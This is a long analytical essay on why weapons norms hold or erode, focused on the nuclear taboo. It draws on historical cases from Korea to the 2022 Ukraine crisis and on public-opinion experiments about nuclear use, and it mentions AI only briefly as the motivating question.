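# Why some security norms hold under pressure and others collapse, and what this implies for AI

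## What a security norm is and which features might make it last

A security norm is a shared expectation about what states or other organisations should and should not do with weapons and force. Most governments expect, for instance, that no state will use nuclear weapons in war and that armies will not fire bullets that expand inside the body. Some norms have lasted for decades among rivals with strong reasons to break them, while others failed quickly. In the early twentieth century, states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities but broke both limits in wartime, as Scharre and Lamberth recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity.

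Why some security norms hold and others collapse is now a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies are discussing limits on military AI and on the training of powerful models. Few of those limits have gone through a war or a serious crisis, but older norms about weapons have a longer record.

### Norms, taboos and treaties

Political scientists mostly work from one of two definitions of a norm. Ronald Jepperson, Alexander Wendt and Peter Katzenstein wrote in 1996 of "collective expectations about proper behavior for a given identity", and Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered a close variant two years later. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks both into the same components: an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform the action or refrain from it. Members of a society must share this expectation, and it must be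 specific enough for them to recognise a violator. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" is a moral principle, not a norm, because it places no duty on anyone in particular. Drinking coffee in the morning is only a habit among American adults, because nobody shames those who skip it.

Jurkovich argues that a norm exists only if people who break it face shaming or some other social penalty. This test works well for norms with a history of violation, but poorly for the norm against using nuclear weapons. Nobody has used them in war since 1945, so researchers have to rely on how leaders talk, plan and argue.

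A taboo is a norm so strong that decision makers rarely consider the forbidden act as an option. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. In her account, the taboo consists of people's beliefs about non-use, not the non-use itself. Decades without a nuclear attack are therefore not enough to show that a taboo exists, and a taboo could have existed even if someone later broke it. She also notes that the nuclear taboo is odd because many taboos keep people away from the forbidden object, while the nuclear powers own the weapons and openly prepare to use them.

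A moratorium is a declared pause in an activity. It binds only as long as those who declared it choose to keep it, so a government can end its own moratorium with an announcement.

Norms, taboos and moratoria are distinct from treaties. A treaty is a legal text, and it does not legally bind a state that has not joined it (a non-party). Jurkovich points out that a law can exist without anyone believing in it or even knowing of it. Her example is the American ban on streaming films without paying, which students in her college dormitory broke without attracting any disapproval. A norm can also exist without a law. Tannenwald writes that the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against UN resolutions that declare the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but have still refrained from using them.

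Scharre and Lamberth conclude from their cases that legal status makes little or no difference to whether restraint lasts. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, while members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement formed in 1985, have kept to its limits on exporting technology for chemical and biological weapons. It is also worth watching whether states keep to treaties they never joined, because a legal duty under the treaty could not explain their restraint.

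### Why "nobody did it" proves little

An army that has a weapon but never fires it may be following a norm. Its commanders may also have feared retaliation, had no use for the weapon, or been lucky that no crisis escalated further. Tannenwald's reasons for nuclear non-use include deterrence, unready forces, a shortage of bombs and chance. She adds that the reasons can change while the conduct stays the same. Restraint that began because bombs were scarce may become a convention and then an obligation, so an explanation that fits a norm's first decade may be wrong for its fifth.

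The usual remedy is to look for cases where one of the rival explanations cannot apply. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald looked for cases that deterrence could not explain in *The Culture of National Security*, a 1996 collection. They listed wars in which nobody used chemical weapons even though there was no threat of retaliation in kind, including the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Fear of such retaliation therefore cannot fully explain why chemical weapons went unused. These cases do not establish whether commanders thought gas would have helped them.

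Records of what leaders said to one another can further narrow the possible reasons for restraint. They may show that a minister rejected an option over fear of retaliation, because the enemy would copy it, or over concern for reputation, because voters would be appalled. The records are hardest to interpret when no one ever raised the option, since that is equally consistent with a taboo and with nobody having any use for the act.

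### Seven features that might make a norm last

Legal scholars have drawn up several lists of factors that make limits on weapons last. Scharre and Lamberth summarise two, one with six factors by Sean Watts and one with eight by Rebecca Crootof. A weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor on both lists. Much of their content fits under seven headings: a bright line, visibility, low military value of violation, a substitute, reciprocity, stigma and organisational fit. These are only candidates for what makes a norm last, and two of them, reciprocity and low military value, can produce restraint without a norm.

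A bright line is a limit drawn so that an act either crosses it or does not, and everyone can tell which. The classic argument for such lines comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, two enemies would both prefer some limit on poison gas but cannot discuss one, so each has to guess which limit the other will recognise. "Some gas" could mean gas against soldiers only, gas for the defender only, or gas after a warning, and neither side can know which version the other has in mind. "No gas" needs no explaining, so both sides can arrive at it separately. Some of the partial limits might be fairer or more sensible than a total ban, but a failure to coordinate at the first attempt may ruin the prospects of any limit at all. Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not in degree.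 He read the Korean War the same way, arguing that the two sides could settle on no atomic weapons but hardly on a maximum size for them.

A bright line also makes the first breach riskier. Once the line is crossed, nobody can be sure of finding a new one in time to stop the war from widening, and a side may accept a limited defeat rather than risk that.

Tannenwald objects that such lines are not ready-made. People had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it as engineers built smaller warheads that blurred it. Panke and Petersohn find that precision can destroy a norm. If strong challengers attack a precise norm while the wider setting is changing, it collapses because nobody can reinterpret it to suit the new conditions. A vague norm in a stable setting survives the same attack.

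Visibility is how likely others are to detect a violation and know who committed it. A government that keeps a burdensome limit wants to know that its rivals keep it too, and it cannot punish a breach it never hears of. Inspections are one way to detect violations, but not the only one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but had no verification clause. Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because states assumed they could watch each other's shipyards. A nerve gas laboratory is much easier to hide than a shipyard. Openness also carries a risk, because information that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike.

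The military value of a violation is the advantage that decision makers believe they would gain by it. If they expect little, they give up little by keeping the norm. Scharre and Lamberth rank military value above every other influence on whether states want arms control. They use it to explain why most governments have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep nuclear ones, which are plainly more terrible. Gas at least forces the enemy to fight in masks, which makes soldiers slower and less accurate, yet most states still leave it alone. Beliefs about military value can also be wrong. The delegates who wrote rules for air attack at The Hague in 1899 did not foresee how little defenders would be able to do against it.

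Even a useful weapon may be easy to give up if a permitted substitute provides most of the same benefit. The ban on lasers that blind permanently, for example, still allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind a soldier for a short time and have much the same effect in a firefight. Crootof's list includes the converse, that a weapon is hard to ban when it is the only means to some end.

Reciprocity is the expectation that the other side will answer a violation with the same act. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in wartime. Reciprocity therefore protects only those who can retaliate. Bashar al-Assad, for example, used gas on his own people in Syria without fear of retribution.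 Reciprocity also depends on visibility, because a victim must know who committed a violation to respond in kind.

Stigma is moral revulsion attached to an act, and it damages a violator's reputation at home and abroad. It can influence leaders without stopping them outright. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* describes how leaders who choose a weapon that people associate with civilian deaths have to defend the choice to sceptical audiences as necessary or exceptional. Officials may eventually share the revulsion, and then their restraint no longer depends on anyone watching. Which acts become stigmatised depends more on history than on logic. Scharre and Lamberth remark that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him. Police forces also regularly fire the expanding bullets that many armies renounce.

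Organisational fit is how well a norm agrees with the plans, training and habits of the organisation that must follow it. Leaders in a crisis choose largely from the options their staffs have prepared. A military service will seldom propose using a weapon it has never bought or practised with, but if it has built its war plans around the weapon, it will have officers, budgets and arguments ready to support its use. Watts lists wide deployment among the things that make a weapon harder to regulate. If no army yet owns a weapon, fewer people inside the bureaucracy will defend it against a ban. A norm can also fit poorly because crews cannot follow it and still do their job.

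The seven features leave out at least one condition that Scharre and Lamberth consider important, the number of states that have to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union kept complicated limits on their missiles for years, but a hundred governments with access to a cheap technology would find even simple limits harder to keep.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

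Governments often argue about norms, and some arguments do more harm than others. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In the first kind, governments accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there, while in the second, someone denies that the norm should bind anyone at all.

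Their example of a dispute over application is the responsibility to protect, which the UN adopted in 2005. Under this principle, states must shield their populations from mass atrocities, and other states must step in if they fail. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the principle. Other governments rejected his reading, and the dispute clarified the norm by establishing that it did not normally cover natural disasters. In the contrasting case, the International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. It was more formal than most moratoria because it was a rule of a treaty body, though members could opt out. By the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. The argument then moved from how to apply the ban to whether there should be one, and the norm began to weaken.

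On this account, disputes over a norm's validity do more damage than disputes over its application. A government that pleads an exception concedes that the rule exists, so others can hold it to the rule, and their condemnation may even strengthen the norm. Once enough governments doubt the rule itself, they stop condemning those who break it. Breaches then spread until nobody describes them as breaches, which is what Deitelhoff and Zimmermann mean by the erosion of a norm. They also expect precise prohibitions to provoke fewer disputes over application than abstract duties to act, which is a reason to favour bright lines. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and their co-authors, examined six cases, from the slave trade to the ban on torture. It reached the same result, but added that norms withstand disputes over application as long as those disputes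 do not become permanent.

In diplomacy, it is hard to tell a dispute over how a norm applies from a challenge to the norm itself, because a government that wants to be rid of a norm has every reason to present its breach as a special case. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, concede that talk of application can hide a deeper challenge or gradually weaken a norm, and Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, likewise suggest that norms may weaken through challenges at the edges. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues instead that states that reject a norm outright nearly always explain why, and that their explanations help to settle what the norm means. That may well be true, but a norm's meaning can be settled even if nobody obeys it.

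### When a norm has held and when it has collapsed

A norm has held if the actors that could gain by breaking it mostly did not, and it has collapsed if breaking it became ordinary policy for a major actor.

The phrase "able to gain" limits the test to states that could benefit from breaking the norm. A country without submarines, for example, shows no restraint by not sinking merchant ships with them. "Mostly" allows for some violations, since most arms agreements have been violated, even the ban on chemical weapons. "Ordinary policy" means that leaders authorise the act and officials plan and repeat it, which excludes a rogue commander's crime or a navigator's mistake. The test covers only conduct, so a norm can pass it because of deterrence or luck. Some norms will fit neither description because they are broken too often to have held, but no major power breaks them routinely.

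A judgment that a norm has held or collapsed applies only to a particular time. Scharre and Lamberth observe that some agreements work for a period and then collapse when technology or politics changes. Norms can also recover. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that claims of norm death are factually wrong. *How Norms Die*, an essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, allows that a norm can lie dormant and then revive. One government may abandon a norm while most others still believe in it, and a later government may adopt it again.

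## Nuclear weapons: no use in war since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nuclear powers have since fought long wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, and have lost some of those wars. Judged by conduct alone, the norm against nuclear use has held. Why it held is harder to establish, because the officials who considered nuclear strikes usually had several reasons to hold back, and moral reasons were seldom the most prominent.

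### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

In 1945, few Americans thought that using the atomic bomb was forbidden. About 86 percent of those polled shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan, according to figures that Tannenwald collects. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima, so the new bomb looked like a continuation of what air forces were already doing. The US Air Force planned to use it on enemy cities in the next war too.

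Explosive power does not cleanly separate nuclear from conventional weapons either. The smallest American nuclear warhead of the Cold War, built for a portable launcher called the Davy Crockett, had the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT. A conventional bomb that the United States dropped in Afghanistan in 2017 had the force of about 11 tons. Radiation still distinguishes the two, but an army could use the smallest nuclear weapons for some of the same jobs as conventional explosives.

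Over about fifteen years, politicians, diplomats and protesters set nuclear weapons apart from conventional ones. President Harry Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian agency, and only the president could order their use. He later explained that the bomb killed "women and children and unarmed people" and that the government therefore had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. The UN General Assembly's first resolution called for eliminating atomic weapons. In August 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic bombs and lethal chemical and biological weapons. Vannevar Bush, the American science official who had drafted the original phrase, recalled that he had mainly meant biological weapons.

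The comparison with poison gas worried American officials. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, joined the War Department in playing down reports of radiation sickness from Japan. That became impossible in the 1950s. By 1953 scientists had found radioactive strontium from weapons tests in animal bones and milk, and the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 set off protests across North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union encouraged the protests because the United States relied more on nuclear weapons than it did. In the mid-1950s, American polls shifted to a majority against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders thought that way.

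Dwight Eisenhower's administration tried to reverse the trend. In October 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the administration had to "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. That month the council adopted a policy of treating them as being as available for use as other munitions. Over the next few years Dulles argued in speeches and articles that small, accurate nuclear weapons need not cause vast destruction. By May 1957 he had concluded that world opinion would not accept them in local wars, and that the United States would look as ruthless as Germany once had if it used them. In 1958 Eisenhower told advisers who were enthusiastic about the new weapons that these were not as powerful as world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear testing the same year.

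Tannenwald's best evidence that the stigma was real comes from Dulles and Eisenhower, because they did not share it. They had small nuclear weapons, wanted the freedom to use them, and believed that other people's revulsion stood in their way. The stigma's effect in an actual war is less clear.

### Korea

In late November 1950, Chinese armies drove UN forces back down the Korean peninsula. When reporters asked whether he might use the atomic bomb, Truman answered that his government had always been actively considering it. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to object.

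Truman's advisers had practical doubts about using atomic bombs in Korea. The stockpile was small, and the air force wanted to save it for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Chinese troops moved in dispersed columns that made poor targets. A strike that failed to stop them would have made the whole arsenal less frightening, while a successful one might have brought the Soviet Union into the war. Allies and Asian governments would have condemned a second atomic attack on Asians. One American official wrote at the time that even if an atomic attack achieved no more than a conventional one, its effect on world opinion would be vastly different. Truman recoiled from the idea but did not rule it out. In April 1951 he released nine atomic bombs to the air force and sent bombers to the Pacific in case the war widened.

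Eisenhower was more willing to use nuclear weapons. In February 1953 he suggested to the National Security Council that the area around Kaesong, near the front, would make a good target for tactical atomic weapons, which were smaller and designed for the battlefield. In May the council accepted a plan for a larger offensive that included atomic strikes. An armistice in July ended the fighting before he had to decide. Tannenwald argues that fear of public reaction at home and abroad held him back. That fear probably made him more reluctant, but the plan remained in place until the armistice, so we cannot conclude from Korea that he would have refused. His Joint Chiefs of Staff still worried that the war had set a precedent of non-use, and they pressed him for a clearer promise that they would have the weapons next time.

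### Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam for years without winning, against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied whether tactical nuclear weapons would help. They found few targets worth a warhead, since North Vietnamese and guerrilla forces moved in small groups under forest cover. They also warned that China or the Soviet Union might give the guerrillas nuclear weapons, and that American ports and air bases in the south would be far better targets than anything the guerrillas had. The report contains almost no moral argument, but Dyson later recalled that the study began because he had heard a general talk casually about using an occasional nuclear weapon. People who object on principle may write down only the reasons they expect a general to accept, so historians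 who rely on those documents can underestimate how much moral objections mattered.

In early 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, the commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, began contingency planning for nuclear weapons under the code name Fracture Jaw. President Lyndon Johnson stopped the planning when he learned of it, because he feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. In April 1972, President Richard Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than bomb the dikes of North Vietnam. Kissinger replied that it would be too much, and Nixon escalated with conventional bombing and mines instead. None of these men treated nuclear use as unthinkable, but a proposal was usually dropped after its first discussion with someone senior.

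### The Gulf War of 1991

Before the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would use chemical weapons, as he had against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. On 9 January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister in Geneva, bringing a letter in which President George H. W. Bush threatened "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, sponsored terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Many people took this as a nuclear threat. Baker wrote in his memoirs that Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

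The military case for using nuclear weapons was also weak. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for nuclear options against Iraqi troops. Powell's staff calculated that seriously damaging just one armoured division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell had already doubted that such weapons were useful on the battlefield. The study convinced him they were not, and he had it destroyed.

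Iraq set fire to the oil wells but did not use gas on the coalition. Bush had avoided what the political scientist Scott Sagan later called the commitment trap, in which a leader who makes a vague nuclear threat and sees an enemy ignore it may feel obliged to carry it out to protect his reputation. A government that keeps quiet about a decision not to use nuclear weapons can benefit from its enemy's fear, but it also teaches other states that vague nuclear threats are useful.

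### Ukraine in autumn 2022

The closest known approach to nuclear use in recent decades came during Russia's war against Ukraine. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) cites reporting that the US administration believed Russia was on the brink of using a tactical nuclear weapon in the second half of 2022. Russian troops had fled most of the Kharkiv region in September and risked being trapped at Kherson. American intelligence learned that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use such a weapon. In October, Russia's defence minister told Western counterparts that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", conventional explosives packed with radioactive material, and Western governments feared he was creating a pretext for nuclear use.

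The United States warned Russia publicly and privately of catastrophic consequences, and in November CIA director William Burns repeated the warning to his Russian counterpart in person. Chinese president Xi Jinping spoke out against nuclear threats the same month. Russian troops withdrew from Kherson in good order, which removed the most obvious occasion for a strike. Vladimir Putin had said in late October that a nuclear attack on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

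Any of these may have been decisive, or Putin may never have come close to ordering a nuclear strike. The Russian records are closed, and the American estimate was a judgement about intentions. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no treaty ally that did, so fear of nuclear retaliation was weaker than it would be in a war with NATO, though Moscow could not be sure how NATO would respond.

### Five explanations of non-use

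Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo based on the belief that they are abhorrent. If she is right, we would expect leaders to reject nuclear strikes even when the strikes would help and nobody could retaliate, and to treat a very small nuclear weapon much like a large one. Leaders who do not share the belief may still obey the taboo because they expect voters and allies to punish them for breaking it. Scholars disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo to the taboo on killing, which people set aside to save their own lives, whereas Harald Müller argues that a prohibition with exceptions is not a taboo. By Müller's definition, Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon had no taboo, because all of them allowed for exceptions or at least discussed them.

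T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use". In his account, governments habitually treat nuclear weapons as different from other weapons and know that breaking this habit would have large effects. They worry that using nuclear weapons would damage their reputation and teach others that nuclear use is acceptable. Such a tradition can guide people who feel no horror at the weapon, but it would probably give way more easily than a taboo when the stakes are high. It fits the presidents' discussions better than a strict taboo does.

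Deterrence theorists attribute the non-use of nuclear weapons to fear of retaliation. This explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but it explains less well why nuclear powers held back in wars against countries without the bomb. Britain did not use nuclear weapons when Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. To explain such cases, deterrence theorists add that a nuclear power may fear that its victim's patron would intervene, or that its own use would set a precedent encouraging nuclear attacks in later wars. Fear of a patron's intervention fits Korea and Vietnam well, but fear of setting a precedent is hard to distinguish from Paul's tradition of non-use.

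Another possible explanation is that nuclear weapons were of little military use in these wars. Officials said they would be of little use against dispersed troops in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. If this is the main reason for restraint, it should end when a government faces a valuable target that only a nuclear weapon can destroy, such as a deeply buried bunker. There have been few clear tests of that. The norm also affects judgements of usefulness, since nuclear strikes were unattractive partly because of the political damage they would do to the attacker.

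The last explanation is luck. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts a single officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of preparing to fire it. Eighty-one years without nuclear use is also weaker statistical evidence than it sounds, because a norm that fails on average once a century could have produced the same record. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 81 years would still be about 44 percent (0.99^81). At 2 percent a year, it would be about 19 percent.

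These explanations are hard to separate because in each of the wars above, most of them were reasons not to use nuclear weapons. This overlap is partly good for the norm, because a president who did not care about morality still had to consider allies, China and a shortage of targets. It also means nobody has seen how well the moral belief would hold if the other reasons disappeared.

### Precise weapons with low yields

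New weapons may remove some of those reasons. The American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT), and half of the missiles aimed at a point should land within 120 to 200 metres of it. With the newer B61-12 bomb, crews can choose a yield of 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons, and half of the bombs may land within five metres of the target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, and that precise weapons might kill as few as 700. The lower figure assumes that the weapons explode high enough to limit fallout.

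*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) argues that researchers have conflated different reasons for nuclear restraint. It criticizes "rationalist" theories for combining two forms of deterrence. Leaders may hold back because nuclear war would be too destructive, or because they believe the other side would carry out its threat. The two can conflict. Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation, which would have been ruinous, but critics doubted that any president would commit national suicide over a small attack. Strategists who focused on destruction could accept this policy, while those who focused on credibility wanted smaller nuclear options.

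Theories about norms usually distinguish the taboo from noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies must not target civilians or kill them out of proportion to a military goal. What most of them leave out, in Goddard and Larkin's view, is that people argue over norms and use one against another. The authors call this contestation. Each source of restraint leads them to a different forecast:

| Source of restraint | Expected effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
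|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | Use becomes more likely, because leaders may expect a small strike to bring a small reply or none |
| Credibility of threats | Use becomes less likely, because an enemy can believe a threat to fire a small weapon |
| Taboo | Little changes, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear |
| Noncombatant immunity | Use becomes more likely, because leaders expect fewer civilian deaths |
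| Contestation | The result depends on which side wins the argument over what makes a weapon acceptable |

American officials have mostly relied on the credibility argument. Defence Secretary Jim Mattis said in 2018 that the United States had to be able to respond in kind to a limited nuclear attack, and that year's Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, called for low-yield warheads on submarine missiles. But James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that more precision could make the weapons more usable. William Perry, a former defence secretary, told the Senate the same year that he could never imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. That reason would not apply to a commander considering a 0.3-kiloton bomb against a remote target.

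If the contestation argument is right, opponents of nuclear weapons could also harm their own cause by calling the weapons indiscriminate and inhumane, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons does. An advocate of precise weapons can answer that a discriminate nuclear weapon should then be acceptable. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter gave a similar reply in the 1980s to American Catholic bishops who condemned deterrence because it depended on mass slaughter. If that view prevailed, the distinction between precise and imprecise weapons would come to matter more than the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goddard and Larkin do not predict which side will win, but they warn that "precise" is misleading, since any nuclear weapon used on a dense city would kill large numbers of people and fallout is hard to predict.

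Schelling's case for "no nuclear weapons" rested on nuclear weapons being different in kind from conventional ones. The taboo survived Dulles's small bombs, but the technology is now much closer to what he promised. This is a serious weakness in an otherwise very clear norm and makes it less durable.

### What people say they would support

Since about 2010 researchers have tested the norm by describing an imaginary crisis to members of the public and varying the details. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans a story in which al-Qaeda was working on a weapon in a laboratory in Syria and the government could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons. Versions of the story differed in how likely each attack was to succeed, and respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when the conventional attack was less likely to work. Pacific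 Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* reports support of 55.7 percent and 77.2 percent in the later versions. In another version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy the laboratory but would kill about 25,000 Syrian civilians, against 100 in the conventional strike. Even then, 39 percent preferred the nuclear option, and 52 percent said they would approve if they learned of it afterwards.

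People who opposed nuclear use did so mainly because they feared it would set a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and no real taboo.

Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test in 2017, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In their scenario, as described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, at a likely cost of 20,000 more American lives, or try to end the war with an air strike on a city. One group of respondents read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a second about a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and a third about a conventional strike that would kill 100,000. Majorities preferred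 the strike to the invasion when it would kill 100,000 people, whether it was nuclear or conventional, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. Almost half preferred the strike that would kill two million, and 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' support for protecting civilians was shallow.

Someone who would have preferred the invasion may still approve of a strike the president has already ordered, and the higher figures that newspapers quoted were for approval. But even the preference figures are high enough to count against a taboo. The strongest evidence against it is that support hardly changed when the weapon killing 100,000 people was nuclear instead of conventional, a difference that should have mattered to people who held a taboo.

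Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the work to Britain, France and Israel in 2022. As Goddard and Larkin summarise it, the publics there also preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, supported nuclear weapons when they worked better, and became less supportive as civilian deaths rose. The finding is therefore not unique to Americans.

Other experiments gave more encouraging results. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about international law and found that rules against attacking civilians lowered support for the attack. Sagan and Valentino have since tested which arguments change minds. In *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, Valentino said that most messages lost their effect once people had heard the counterarguments, except the warning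 about setting a precedent. People's own explanations are consistent with this. In autumn 2024, about 2,400 Americans answered a version of the Iran story and wrote down their reasons. Among those whose main reason was that one nuclear attack would invite others, nearly 99 percent chose to continue the ground war.

Smetana and Onderco ran the most relevant recent test in June 2024, surveying a representative sample of 1,600 Russians with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. In a scenario where Russia was losing a war in the Baltics, 71 percent opposed a nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland. About the same share opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, even though Russia would otherwise lose Crimea. Support was higher, at 36 percent, for a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea. The share who accepted a strike on NATO had hardly changed after more than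 two years of war and nuclear talk on television, from 28 percent in 2021, before the invasion, to 29 percent in 2024. Respondents in a repressive state may hide their opinions, but official rhetoric would, if anything, have encouraged them to sound more hawkish.

Ordinary polls usually find far more opposition to nuclear weapons than these experiments do. In *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) say this is because people answer a standard question with a considered general opinion but react emotionally to a crisis story. A real crisis would be more like the story, but it would last longer than a survey and include opponents of nuclear use making their case.

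### Whether public opinion matters

One reply is that the public does not launch nuclear weapons, so a taboo among presidents, ministers and generals would be enough, even if citizens who have never thought about the subject say careless things to a pollster. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan 2025) supports this reply with experiments in which American military officers and strategists were considerably more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the subject answered more like the experts. Logan's explanation is that most people know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them, so the details of a scenario easily sway them.

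Reid Pauly found a similar pattern in war games played from 1958 to 1972. The American officials who took part worried about retaliation, but also about looking like warmongers. They knew they were playing a game, so their behavior is limited evidence of how officials would make a real decision.

Elite restraint still depends partly on public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment with sitting members of the British Parliament and with American and British government employees. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), those who learned that the public supported nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons became significantly more willing to endorse it. This weakens the case for relying on expert caution. Public revulsion restrained Eisenhower and Dulles, who felt none themselves.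 If a future public were enthusiastic about nuclear use, the same mechanism would push leaders toward it.

Average preferences may also be the wrong measure when one person can order a nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on Iran experiments that began in 2019 and finds that preferences vary a good deal with context and personality. It advises against assuming that leaders will reason in one standard way or avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. Cautious officers would help only if they could slow down or change the leader's decision.

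### Threats and doctrine since 2022

In January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It invaded Ukraine the next month, and by 2024, as Smetana and Onderco put it, nuclear sabre-rattling had become almost routine. In November 2024 Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The previous version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the Russian state. The new one requires only that the attack pose a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both.

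The doctrine was tested on the day Putin approved it, when Ukrainian forces fired American missiles at a target inside Russia. The doctrine had lowered Russia's stated threshold for using nuclear weapons, but Russia responded two days later by hitting the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile that could carry nuclear warheads but did not.

Other governments have also talked more openly about nuclear force. In May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes between India and Pakistan, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would no longer tolerate nuclear blackmail. That August, President Donald Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to remarks by Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president. In February 2026, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired. Tannenwald had argued that such agreements strengthen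 the taboo indirectly, because they create more places where a government would have to defend a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this. CISAC published *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, while World Politics Review published *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo*. The survey evidence is also mixed. *Hawks in the making?* followed the same Europeans from September 2020 to June 2022 and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons after the invasion. Russians, as described above, hardly changed. Of 1,500 Americans surveyed by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83 percent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area, and people with military training gave the same answer as everyone else. Carpenter, who teaches there, told UMass Amherst that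 the taboo might be getting stronger. But her evidence comes from direct questions about law and policy, which tend to produce more restrained answers than a crisis story. In June 2026 researchers presented *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine*, which repeated pre-2022 experiments with 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. That should allow a better comparison than surveys with different questions, but the conference abstract gives no results.

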